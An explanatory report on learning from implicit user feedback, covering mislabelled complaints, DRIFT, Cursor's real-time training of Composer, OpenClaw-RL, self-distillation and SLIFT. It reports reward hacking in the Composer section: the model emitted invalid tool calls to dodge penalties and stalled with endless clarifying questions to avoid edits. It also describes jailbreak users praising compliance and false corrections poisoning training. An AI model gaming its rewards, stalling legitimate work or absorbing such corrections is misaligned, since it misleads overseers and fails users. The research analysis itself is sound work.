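Because praise is rare, complaints can make up a large share of what a classifier labels as praise, even if it mislabels only a small share of complaints. Suppose a log has 1,000 user turns, of which 100 are complaints, 20 are praise and 880 are neutral. If the classifier recognises praise well but also labels 10% of complaints and 1% of neutral turns as praise, about a quarter of the turns it labels as praise will be complaints.

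| What the user wrote | Turns | Share labelled praise | Number labelled praise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaint | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Praise | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Neither | 880 | 1% | about 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 37 |

Ten of the 37 "positive" turns (about 27%) are complaints, and fewer than half are praise. A developer who trains on all 37 as examples of good answers therefore makes ten polarity errors. An answer that drew a complaint is also ten times as likely to be in the training data as one that drew a neutral message.

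The damage depends on whether the developer also uses the negative labels. If the classifier labels 10 of 100 complaints as positive and the other 90 as negative, and each label is worth +1 or −1, the average score of an answer that drew a complaint is −0.8, so the errors weaken the penalty but don't reverse it. The risk is greatest when a developer keeps only the positive turns, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did in their main training experiment, because this discards the correctly labelled complaints and keeps the mislabelled ones.

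Their own data suggests that 10% may be too high. Mixtral never confused praise with a complaint in the 58 pieces of feedback it found. At least 49 of these were complaints, so the true rate of mistaking complaints for praise could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, complaints would make up 18% of the positives in the example. Liu and colleagues found a worse mixture with GPT-4o-mini. Only 25.8% of the messages it labelled as praise in the full conversations were praise, and the rest were complaints or neutral.

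Some messages contain both praise and a complaint. Liu and colleagues quote a user who praised an incomplete answer and asked for the rest: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The researchers gave each message only one label, so the label for a message like this omits either the praise or the complaint. Only five of the 443 messages they annotated were of this kind.

### Follow-up questions, refusals and jailbreaks

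Researchers disagree about whether a follow-up question is positive or negative feedback. If a chatbot explains how to calculate a mortgage payment and the user asks, "Why do you divide by twelve?", the explanation might have left something out, or it might have made the user curious. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for information that should have been in the answer as negative. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as positive because they suggest that the user is engaged. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule, in which follow-ups are positive and attempts to fix an answer are negative.

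Peng and colleagues also relabel a neutral message as positive if the user reacted positively within two turns of it and the subject was similar. This added 12,310 positive examples. They judged the rule right in 90% of the 20 cases they checked, but it could still give credit to a poor answer that came between two good ones.

Users sometimes complain about correct refusals, in writing as well as through thumbs-down ratings, and a model that learns from these complaints may stop refusing. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for these cases and corrected about 572 labels, 0.3% of the 186,000 in their final dataset.

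Correcting those few labels greatly increased how often the researchers' smaller reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer when the request was dangerous. It did so 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. The model trained without the corrections had learned to favour answering whether or not the request was dangerous, so it did better on harmless requests. There it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal 97.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the model trained with the corrections.

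Praise can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users praised models for complying with improper requests. Some LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get round its safety rules) and encouraged it whenever it complied. The praise is sincere and correctly labelled, but rewarding these answers would make the chatbot less safe.

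Refusals were too rare to explain most of the complaints. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of the answers they sampled, and the share was about the same whether users responded with complaints, praise or something else.

### Training on the complaint or only on its sign

A developer could use a complaint solely to make the model less likely to repeat the answer that drew it. Liu and colleagues tested this with KTO, a training method that makes answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace those that had drawn complaints, and trained models to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set using only the original request and another using the first answer and the complaint as well.

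The trained models were Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, both small and old by current standards. GPT-4 scored them on MT-Bench, a set of short test questions written by people, and WildBench, which uses longer requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

| Test, model and source of conversations | Before training | Sign only | Rewritten without the complaint | Rewritten with the complaint |
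|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.15 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, LMSYS | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.08 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 26.0 | 21.3 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, WildChat | 26.0 | 24.3 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral, LMSYS | −19.0 | −18.8 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
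| WildBench, Mistral, WildChat | −19.0 | 11.7 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative lowered Vicuna's WildBench score but raised Mistral's, which started much lower. Using the content of the complaints improved three of the four results on the short questions but lowered all four on the long ones. Most of the gain over the original models probably came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than either.

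Complaints didn't help much in finding the answers most worth rewriting. In three of the four cases on WildBench, rewriting randomly chosen answers worked slightly better than rewriting answers that had drawn complaints, and in the fourth it worked clearly better.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. Rewriting the answer to address the complaint pairs a vegan recipe with a request that didn't ask for one. A model trained on many such examples could start adding restrictions that other users don't want.

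Labelling errors may be another reason. The training data came from messages that GPT-4o-mini had classed as negative, but in the test on full conversations, only 29.9% of the messages it classed this way were negative. Many of the "complaints" used to rewrite answers may therefore have been ordinary new requests. These would be misleading as feedback, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a developer could learn from real complaints.

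Peng and colleagues had more success with labels from a stronger model. They trained a reward model only on users' messages, sorted into four levels from rejection to satisfaction. The larger version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a misleading style can make the worse answer look better. Eight conventional reward models scored between 42.1% and 62.8%. On RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users also gave better results.

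### Judges that prefer the unfixed answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that complaints are useful and that the usual tests undervalue them. They had Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers, once with the user's complaint and once without. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and decided whether each revision had addressed it.

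Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that shouldn't affect what other users get, such as the one about the vegan recipe. Their filter model kept only 47.9% of the complaints. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash then fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, compared with 53% and 26% for Qwen3-8B.

The judge then compared the two revisions without reading the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge should always have preferred it. For Gemini 3 Flash, it did so 34.0% of the time, preferred the unfixed answer 62.8% of the time, and called the rest ties. For Qwen3-8B, it preferred the fixed answer 54.0% of the time and the unfixed one 40.5%.

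These figures depend on the judge's decisions about what counts as fixed, and a human annotator who checked 63 of those decisions on real data often disagreed. The kappa was only 0.24, which means the judge and the annotator agreed on about 68% of cases if chance agreement was 58%, as in the earlier example. The test also favours the revision based on the complaint, because the judge's criterion is whether the answer did what the user wanted. If the user is wrong about the facts, a false answer can count as fixed.

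A second experiment gives more reliable evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They took 500 good answers to difficult questions and had a model introduce a single error into each, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential step. Doing this in four ways produced 2,000 faulty answers, and they wrote a complaint about each error. Here the human annotations agreed well with the judge (kappa 0.81). The complaint raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and by more than 30 percentage points for Qwen3-8B.

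The bias against fixed answers was smaller in this experiment. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the error, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. The judge could easily recognise the errors when nothing else had changed, choosing the original answer over the faulty one at least 96.6% of the time. It did worse when the revisions also differed in other ways. Without a complaint, the models made more changes to tone, length and layout, and the judge seems to have favoured these changes.

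More detailed complaints helped more. In a smaller test, complaints that explained how to fix the error raised the repair rate by about 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Complaints that only identified the problem raised it by 6 and 17 points, and those that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10. A system that records only that the feedback was negative therefore keeps some of the benefit but loses more than half.

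This reply weakens one part of Liu and colleagues' case. They had also used a reward model to compare rewritten answers. On LMSYS, it scored the version based on the complaint higher only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. The 19% result may be mostly a failure of the test, since a reward model given only the original request can't detect what the user was missing.

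Biased judging doesn't fully explain the training results. GPT-4 scored both MT-Bench and WildBench, yet using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench and worsened them on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual answers, not training. They expect their findings to hold in training too, but a complaint that helps a model fix one user's answer won't necessarily help it answer the next user.

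### Learning from dissatisfaction with DRIFT

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, built a training method around the fact that users express dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. They used WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. They first trained on 491 pairs of answers in which the user was dissatisfied with the original and satisfied with the revision.

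The rest had a disliked answer but no better one to compare it with. DRIFT uses the disliked answer as the rejected one and asks the model being trained to write a new answer, which becomes the chosen one. The model gets the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve.

DRIFT then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is

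loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

where x is the request, y⁺ is the new answer, y⁻ is the disliked one, π is the model under training and π₀ is a fixed earlier copy. The number β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. At first both copies are the same, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the new answer twice as likely and the disliked one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63.

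After each round, the updated model writes new answers for the next round. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the two answers in each pair different enough to learn from. In IterDPO, a rival method, the model writes both answers, which can become so similar that training towards one nearly cancels out training away from the other. SPIN, another rival method, treats answers that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected.

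The researchers tested all three methods on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives scores after two rounds. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of comparisons in which an LLM judge chose the trained model's answer over a reference model's.

| Training | WildBench, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 55.1 | 36.7% |
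| 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 42.7% | 54.9 | 40.3% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 20.6% | 44.0 | 18.6% |
| IterDPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 41.2% | 56.6 | 48.3% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 43.8% | 57.6 | 46.8% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 46.6% | 58.3 | 45.3% |

DRIFT improved both models and did better than the other methods on most measures. The 491 pairs produced more than half of the smaller model's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Adjusting for answer length reduced that model's total gain from 9 points to about 3. In a longer run, the 7B model's WildBench score with DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell slightly in the fifth. With SPIN and IterDPO, its score got worse after the first round.

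It is less clear that the users' dissatisfaction caused the improvement. The rejected answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, and newer models might improve by moving away from such answers even if nobody had complained about them. SPIN's poor results fit this explanation too, because it trained the models to imitate old ChatGPT answers that users had liked. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where the rejected answers were chosen using GPT-4's scores instead of users' complaints. Training on that data raised the 14B model's WildBench score to 59.3, slightly higher than with real dissatisfaction.

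DRIFT also assumes that the new answer is better than the disliked one, and no person checks this. If a user complains that the chatbot should have agreed with a weak business plan, the model may write a more flattering answer, and training would then favour it over the honest one. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or successful jailbreaks, but those tests don't measure flattery. A version in which the model wrote its new answers from the original request, without reading the complaint, did nearly as well and still beat both rival methods. A developer could therefore avoid this source of flattery with little loss in performance, although training would still treat the honest answer as the rejected one in every such pair.

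## Systems that learn from users while in use

Developers who train on saved conversations have time to check the labels first, but a system that learns while people use it may leave only a few hours for this. Developers described two such systems in March 2026. Cursor's coding model learns from the reactions of programmers who use it, and OpenClaw-RL trains a personal assistant on the messages it receives.

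### A new version every five hours

Cursor's model, Composer, works inside a code editor, where it reads files, runs commands and changes code at a programmer's request. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor trains Composer on real users' reactions because the person supervising the work is much harder to simulate than a computer.

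At the start of each cycle, software in the editor turns programmers' actions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people using the current version, converts the signals into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs its own tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real work. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

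This speed lets Cursor train its model on reactions to the current version, or one very close to it. Training on reactions to older versions would be harder and would make the model more likely to overdo a behavior that no longer helps. Because the rewards are noisy, each update needs a large batch.

In A/B tests, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the programmer's code, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Counting dissatisfied messages against the model avoids counting every reply in its favour. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or how they recognised dissatisfaction. If 20% of responses had drawn a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to 19.4%. If the same signals also served as rewards, the test shows that training raised the rewards, which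 is weaker evidence that programmers got better code.

Users can also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this can distort A/B tests of language models, because people's later prompts depend on the model's earlier responses. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users are dissatisfied with 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The overall dissatisfaction rate is 18%. If users stop making half of the hard requests, the rate falls to 14.4%, even though the model has not improved. Cursor's figures could include this effect, though nothing in them shows that they do.

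### Broken commands and endless questions

Composer issues tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format, to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. As derived earlier, discarding such an example can have the same effect as rewarding it. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. They fixed it by keeping the invalid calls and using them as negative examples.

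In the second, subtler failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never went away. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

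The company hasn't published the formula, but an invented one shows the difficulty. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and −1 if they reject it, and a question earns 0. On a hard task where 40% of edits succeed, editing earns −0.2 on average, so asking is better. If the programmer's reply raises the chance of success only to 45%, editing still earns −0.1 on average, so the model does best to ask again and may never edit anything.

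Now suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.3 points. On the hard task, editing at once (−0.2) scores higher than asking first (−0.4) or asking without ever editing (−0.3). If a reply would instead raise the chance of success to 90%, asking first scores 0.5, so the model still asks useful questions. The penalty has to be about right, because if it were too large, the model would guess what people meant.

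Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because people with work to do are more likely than a benchmark to reject bad results. They regard each attempted hack as a kind of bug report, but that is true only if someone notices it. Cursor found the excess of questions by tracking the edit rate, but a programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw that nobody has spotted, and a reward for kept edits would count that edit as a success.

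Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests that could help here. One covers ambiguous requests, and another covers questions that Composer should answer without changing any code. A model that rarely edits code could do well on the second test, so Cursor also needs tests that require edits, such as CursorBench.

Cursor now gets most feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because people will be judging a finished result. One reward would then cover much more work, making it harder to identify the step that caused a complaint. For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor added text feedback to the rewards, partly because a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an incorrect tool call as an example of a mistake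 that triggers this text feedback.

### Other products that learn in service

Cursor had already used the method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the retrained version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

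RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this approach. Its software logs a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 15 seconds reading a good suggestion before accepting it, the software will already have logged a rejection. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to train reward models from such data without treating a missing reaction as a definite rejection.

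Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, updates the model that suggests searches on its home page every day, using rewards based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the daily updates raised the click-through rate in a ten-day A/B test. Because clicks were also the reward, this shows that the training worked as designed, but not whether shoppers found better things. In a separate 30-day test, orders were 10.31% higher and retention after seven days was 3.73% higher, but that test covered the whole suggestion system, not just the daily updates.

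*SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and keeps learning from the results. In a 160-day A/B test, it raised conversions by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another. A sale is much harder to misread than a click, but sales are rare. Each salesperson converted only about two extra customers during the test.

### How OpenClaw-RL turns a reply into training

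OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on people's own devices. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the model behind it from ordinary use. When a user sends a message, the system treats it as a reaction to the assistant's previous message. A judge model scores that earlier message while the assistant answers the new one, so nobody has to wait for the training. The system also treats the results of tool calls as reactions.

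The judge votes +1 if the assistant's message fulfilled the user's intent, −1 if it didn't, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The system can run the judge several times and use the majority vote as the reward. If each vote has an independent 80% chance of being right, at least two of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if the judge's instructions lead it to misread a certain kind of message, all three votes will tend to be wrong together. When Wang and colleagues tested agents on general computer tasks, they used three votes for agents that operate a screen and one for the others.

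Because one score covers the whole answer, the judge also checks whether the user's message contains a useful correction. If so, it summarises the correction as a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Use the 2024 figures". The system adds the hint to the original request and measures how this changes the probability of each token.

Training combines the two signals:

loss = w₁ · L(score) + w₂ · L(hint)

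Both weights are normally 1. L(score) makes the whole answer more or less likely, depending on the vote. L(hint) works on individual tokens. At each position, it considers the model's four most likely tokens, and gives each token v an adjustment

A(v) = s(v) · clip[log π(v | with hint) − log π(v | without hint)]

where s(v) is the token's share of the probability among the four, and "clip" limits the difference to between −1 and +1. A positive adjustment makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

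Suppose the model gives "2023" a probability of 60% without the hint and 5% with it, and "2024" a probability of 30% without the hint and 90% with it. The differences in log probability are −2.5 and +1.1, which the limit reduces to −1 and +1. If the four tokens account for nearly all the probability, "2023" gets an adjustment of −0.6 and "2024" gets +0.3. The hint hardly changes the probabilities of the tokens that set out the table, so L(hint) barely adjusts them.

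The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens the least. This makes training more stable. With a larger model, picking hints at random instead raised the average number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1. But the rule favours hints that fit what the model was already likely to write, and these may not be the most accurate.

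### Results from simulated users

In the personal-assistant experiments, Wang and colleagues used a language model instead of real people. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used OpenClaw for school maths homework. The student disliked answers that looked AI-written, with bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. Training succeeded once the assistant's first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took, so lower numbers are better. Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user without changing the model.

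| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked much better than using either alone. With separate models, the combination was no faster than keeping notes, although notes take up space in every later conversation.

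The simulated users' reactions were also unusually easy to interpret. They were instructed to ask for a rewrite if the answer didn't suit them and, once it did, to ask the assistant to save it to a file. They had no reason to change their minds or to build on an answer they liked. Almost all their requests to change an answer were therefore complaints, so the results can't show how well the judge handles requests that aren't.

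### Is a change request negative feedback?

The judge's instructions say "A change request IS negative feedback" and warn against treating one as a neutral new instruction. The judge reads only the assistant's message and the user's next one, not the earlier request. Applying the rule to three versions of the sales example shows why this matters.

| What happened | User's next message | What it shows about the answer | Counting replies | OpenClaw-RL's rule |
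|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Asked for 2024, got 2023 | "Change it to 2024" | It was wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Asked for 2023, got 2023, changed their mind | "Change it to 2024" | It was right | +1 | −1 |
| Asked for 2024, got 2024, wanted to add to it | "Put the 2023 figures next to them" | It was useful | +1 | Probably −1 |

In the first case, the rule prevents the polarity error of counting every reply as a success. In the second, it makes the opposite error by penalising a correct answer. The judge receives exactly the same text in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The hint makes things worse because it trains the model to give the 2024 figures to someone who asked for 2023.

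The third case depends on how the judge interprets the instructions, which also give +1 when the user "moves on". If the user had written "Great, now put the 2023 figures next to them", the judge might well vote +1. Without the "Great", the message is a request to modify the assistant's work, which the instructions list as a negative signal.

Penalising every answer that draws a change request can still push training towards good answers overall. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good, and users request changes to 10% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones. The system then penalises 80 good answers and 100 bad ones. Nearly half of the penalties are mistakes, but a bad answer is five times as likely as a good one to get a penalty.

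On creative work, it could reward a worse draft more than a better one. Suppose 100 people get a promising first draft, and 60 ask for changes (−1) while 40 move on (+1), so the draft averages −0.2. Of 100 people who get a hopeless draft, 30 ask for changes and 70 give up and start something else. If the judge counts 35 of those 70 as moving on and 35 as unrelated (0), the hopeless draft averages +0.05. The system would then learn to prefer the hopeless draft, partly because it counted giving up as success.

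Giving the judge the original request would separate the first two cases. For the third, the judge would also need instructions that distinguish a repair from an addition.

### Learning from the follow-up without a score

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid scoring the answer altogether. They give the model the original request again, together with the user's follow-up, and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it gave. The adjustment for token i is

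Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)]

where x is the conversation up to and including the request, y is the answer, y₍<i₎ is the part of the answer before token i, and o is the follow-up. In their example, a user says to answer only YES or NO, and asks whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." With the objection in view, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages those words and not the "YES".

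The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns to behave without the follow-up as it would have behaved with it. In its general form, training minimises

loss = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, y₍<i₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍<i₎))

The model given the follow-up is the teacher and stays fixed during each update. OpenClaw-RL's hints work similarly, but a judge first decides whether the message contains a correction and rewrites it.

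To test the method, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain feedback. They also tried 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on tests of general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0), instruction following (IFEval), hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard) and knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
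|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but they were larger when the researchers selected conversations with feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on ArenaHard. When the researchers instead trained this model to imitate every logged answer, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

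The method also handles a change of subject well. In one example, the model writes an email and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" The question hardly affects the probability of anything in the email, so the update is close to zero. OpenClaw-RL's judge would have to determine whether the user had changed the subject.

A user's change of mind is harder to handle. If someone gets the 2023 figures they asked for and then writes "Change it to 2024", the model that sees the follow-up will give "2023" a lower probability, because it is instructed to let the later message guide the answer. Training would then discourage a correct response. It would mainly penalise the year, whereas a score of −1 penalises the whole table. As with the vegan recipe, a user who asks for an extra column could also teach the model to add one that nobody requested.

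### Separating repairs from additions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published a method in August 2026 that sorts the parts of a message before training on them. A language model first splits the user's message into separate points. It then compares each point with the original request, without the answer, and assigns it one of three labels. If V is the set of all fully valid answers to the request, the labels mean:

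- Fix: every answer in V satisfies the point, so an answer that doesn't is wrong or incomplete.
- Spec: some answers in V satisfy the point and others don't, so it is an optional refinement.
- Null: the point gives no reliable direction, for example because it conflicts with the request, asks for something separate or only expresses annoyance.

This handles all three versions of the sales example. If the user asked for 2024 and got 2023, "Change it to 2024" is a Fix. If the user asked for 2023, the same words conflict with the original request, so they are Null and have no effect on training. A request to add the 2023 figures to a correct 2024 table is a Spec.

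The method, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to a frozen language model. The first, the Generalist, learns only from Fixes, by minimising the average over tokens of

KL(p ‖ p(Fix)) + λ · KL(p ‖ p(original))

where p is the Generalist's distribution over the next token, p(Fix) is the frozen model's distribution when it can read the Fixes, and p(original) is its distribution when it can't. With λ at 0.5, the second term holds the Generalist back. Suppose the frozen model has to choose between "2023" and "2024", and gives "2024" a probability of 30% without the Fix and 90% with it. The Generalist's target is then about 77%.

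The second add-on, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP or APPLY with a short instruction for improving the answer. It learns to predict the right output from examples that the frozen model wrote using Specs. The Specialist never reads the Specs, so it has to learn when a refinement suits a request. When trained without KEEP examples, it intervened where it shouldn't have, and Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2.

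Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. They trained on 15,000 interactions from WildFB, a collection of real users' feedback taken from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation from the whole follow-up | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| SLIFT, Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
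| SLIFT, Fixes and Specs | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Self-distillation made the model worse on all three tests, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that it improved the same model. The two teams used different samples of conversations, and Li and colleagues trained an add-on of limited size. Each team got better results from its own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either team's results.

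The labels also help to test OpenClaw-RL's rule. In the real users' feedback, the frozen Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points as Fixes (necessary repairs), 42.9% as Specs (optional refinements) and 37.7% as Null. A system that counts both Fixes and Specs as evidence of failure will therefore penalise many answers that did what the user had asked. When Li and colleagues assigned labels without the original request, which OpenClaw-RL's judge also lacks, the AlpacaEval score fell from 47.7 to 44.3, slightly below the untrained model's.

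A stronger language model checked 1,500 of these labels from the real users' data and agreed with 83% to 85% of each kind. It classed 9% of the Fixes as optional, so some personal preferences would still have become part of the model's default behaviour.

Li and colleagues also found that simulated users' feedback was easier to use than real users'. A language model judged 97% of simulated users' first feedback messages to be relevant, specific, supported by the conversation and possible to act on, compared with 50% of real users'. The gap was nearly as large when the kinds of task were matched (97% and 54%). OpenClaw-RL used different simulated users, but it would probably learn more slowly from real ones too.

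### Mistaken and hostile corrections

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets the correct answer, Canberra, and replies, "No, it's Sydney." OpenClaw-RL's instructions would lead the judge to vote −1, and the judge might turn the false correction into a hint. The judge may detect the error, but its instructions don't require it to check whether the user is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

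With self-distillation, the damage depends on how much a user's objection lowers the probability the model gives to a correct answer. Suppose the model first gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 95%. If the objection lowers this only to 94%, the adjustment is about −0.01 and training changes almost nothing. If the objection lowers it to 60%, the adjustment is −0.46, and training makes "Sydney" more likely even for users who never object. This is a realistic risk, since the ordinary assistant that Naveed and Fain tested often abandoned correct answers under pressure.

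Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the adjustment for a whole answer averages r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the hidden reward of the user who wrote the follow-up and Z is a normalising term. In effect, the method trains the model to satisfy that user, whatever they want. The researchers accept that it doesn't by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback, and suggest adding principles to the prompt containing the model's instructions for using the follow-up.

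SLIFT should label "it's Sydney" Null, because no valid answer can satisfy it. But the language model that is learning also assigns the label, so it can't reliably reject an error it also makes. If it labels the false claim a Fix, the Generalist learns the claim as a requirement. The labelling instructions also contain no safety test. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request and the user replies "Give me the actual steps", the steps could count as something every complete answer must include.

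SLIFT's caution also means that it learns nothing from bare complaints. A reply such as "That's useless" contains no instruction, so SLIFT labels it Null, and the bad answer remains as likely as before. OpenClaw-RL would at least make that answer less likely. A developer could combine the two methods by letting a bare complaint lower an answer's score but requiring a Fix before training the model towards anything new. However, a hostile user could still use bare complaints to suppress correct answers.

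The harm also depends on how many people share the model. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulations, a model that had learned from 50 interactions with one user suited that user better than the original model did in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A mistaken lesson in a personal assistant can therefore be undone quickly, and it affects only one person. In a shared model, a small group of persistent users might change the answers other people get just as fast, unless the developer limits each account's contribution to an update.

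## Whether the evidence from social media feeds applies to AI assistants

The clearest examples of polarity errors come from social media feeds, which gave posts points for furious replies. Assistants work differently because people usually bring them a task and say in words what they want. The conclusion that assistants will repeat the feeds' error depends on four premises.

| Premise | What remains if only this premise is false |
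|---|---|
| Developers train assistants on behaviour whose polarity is uncertain | Training favours answers that users approve of, which may still be flattery |
| Dissatisfied users produce much of that behaviour | The sign is right on average, but may be wrong for some topics or users |
| The model can change how often users produce it | The company misjudges its product, but training can't make the misread behaviour more common |
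| Developers don't catch the error before the next update | One version gets worse and the next one repairs it |

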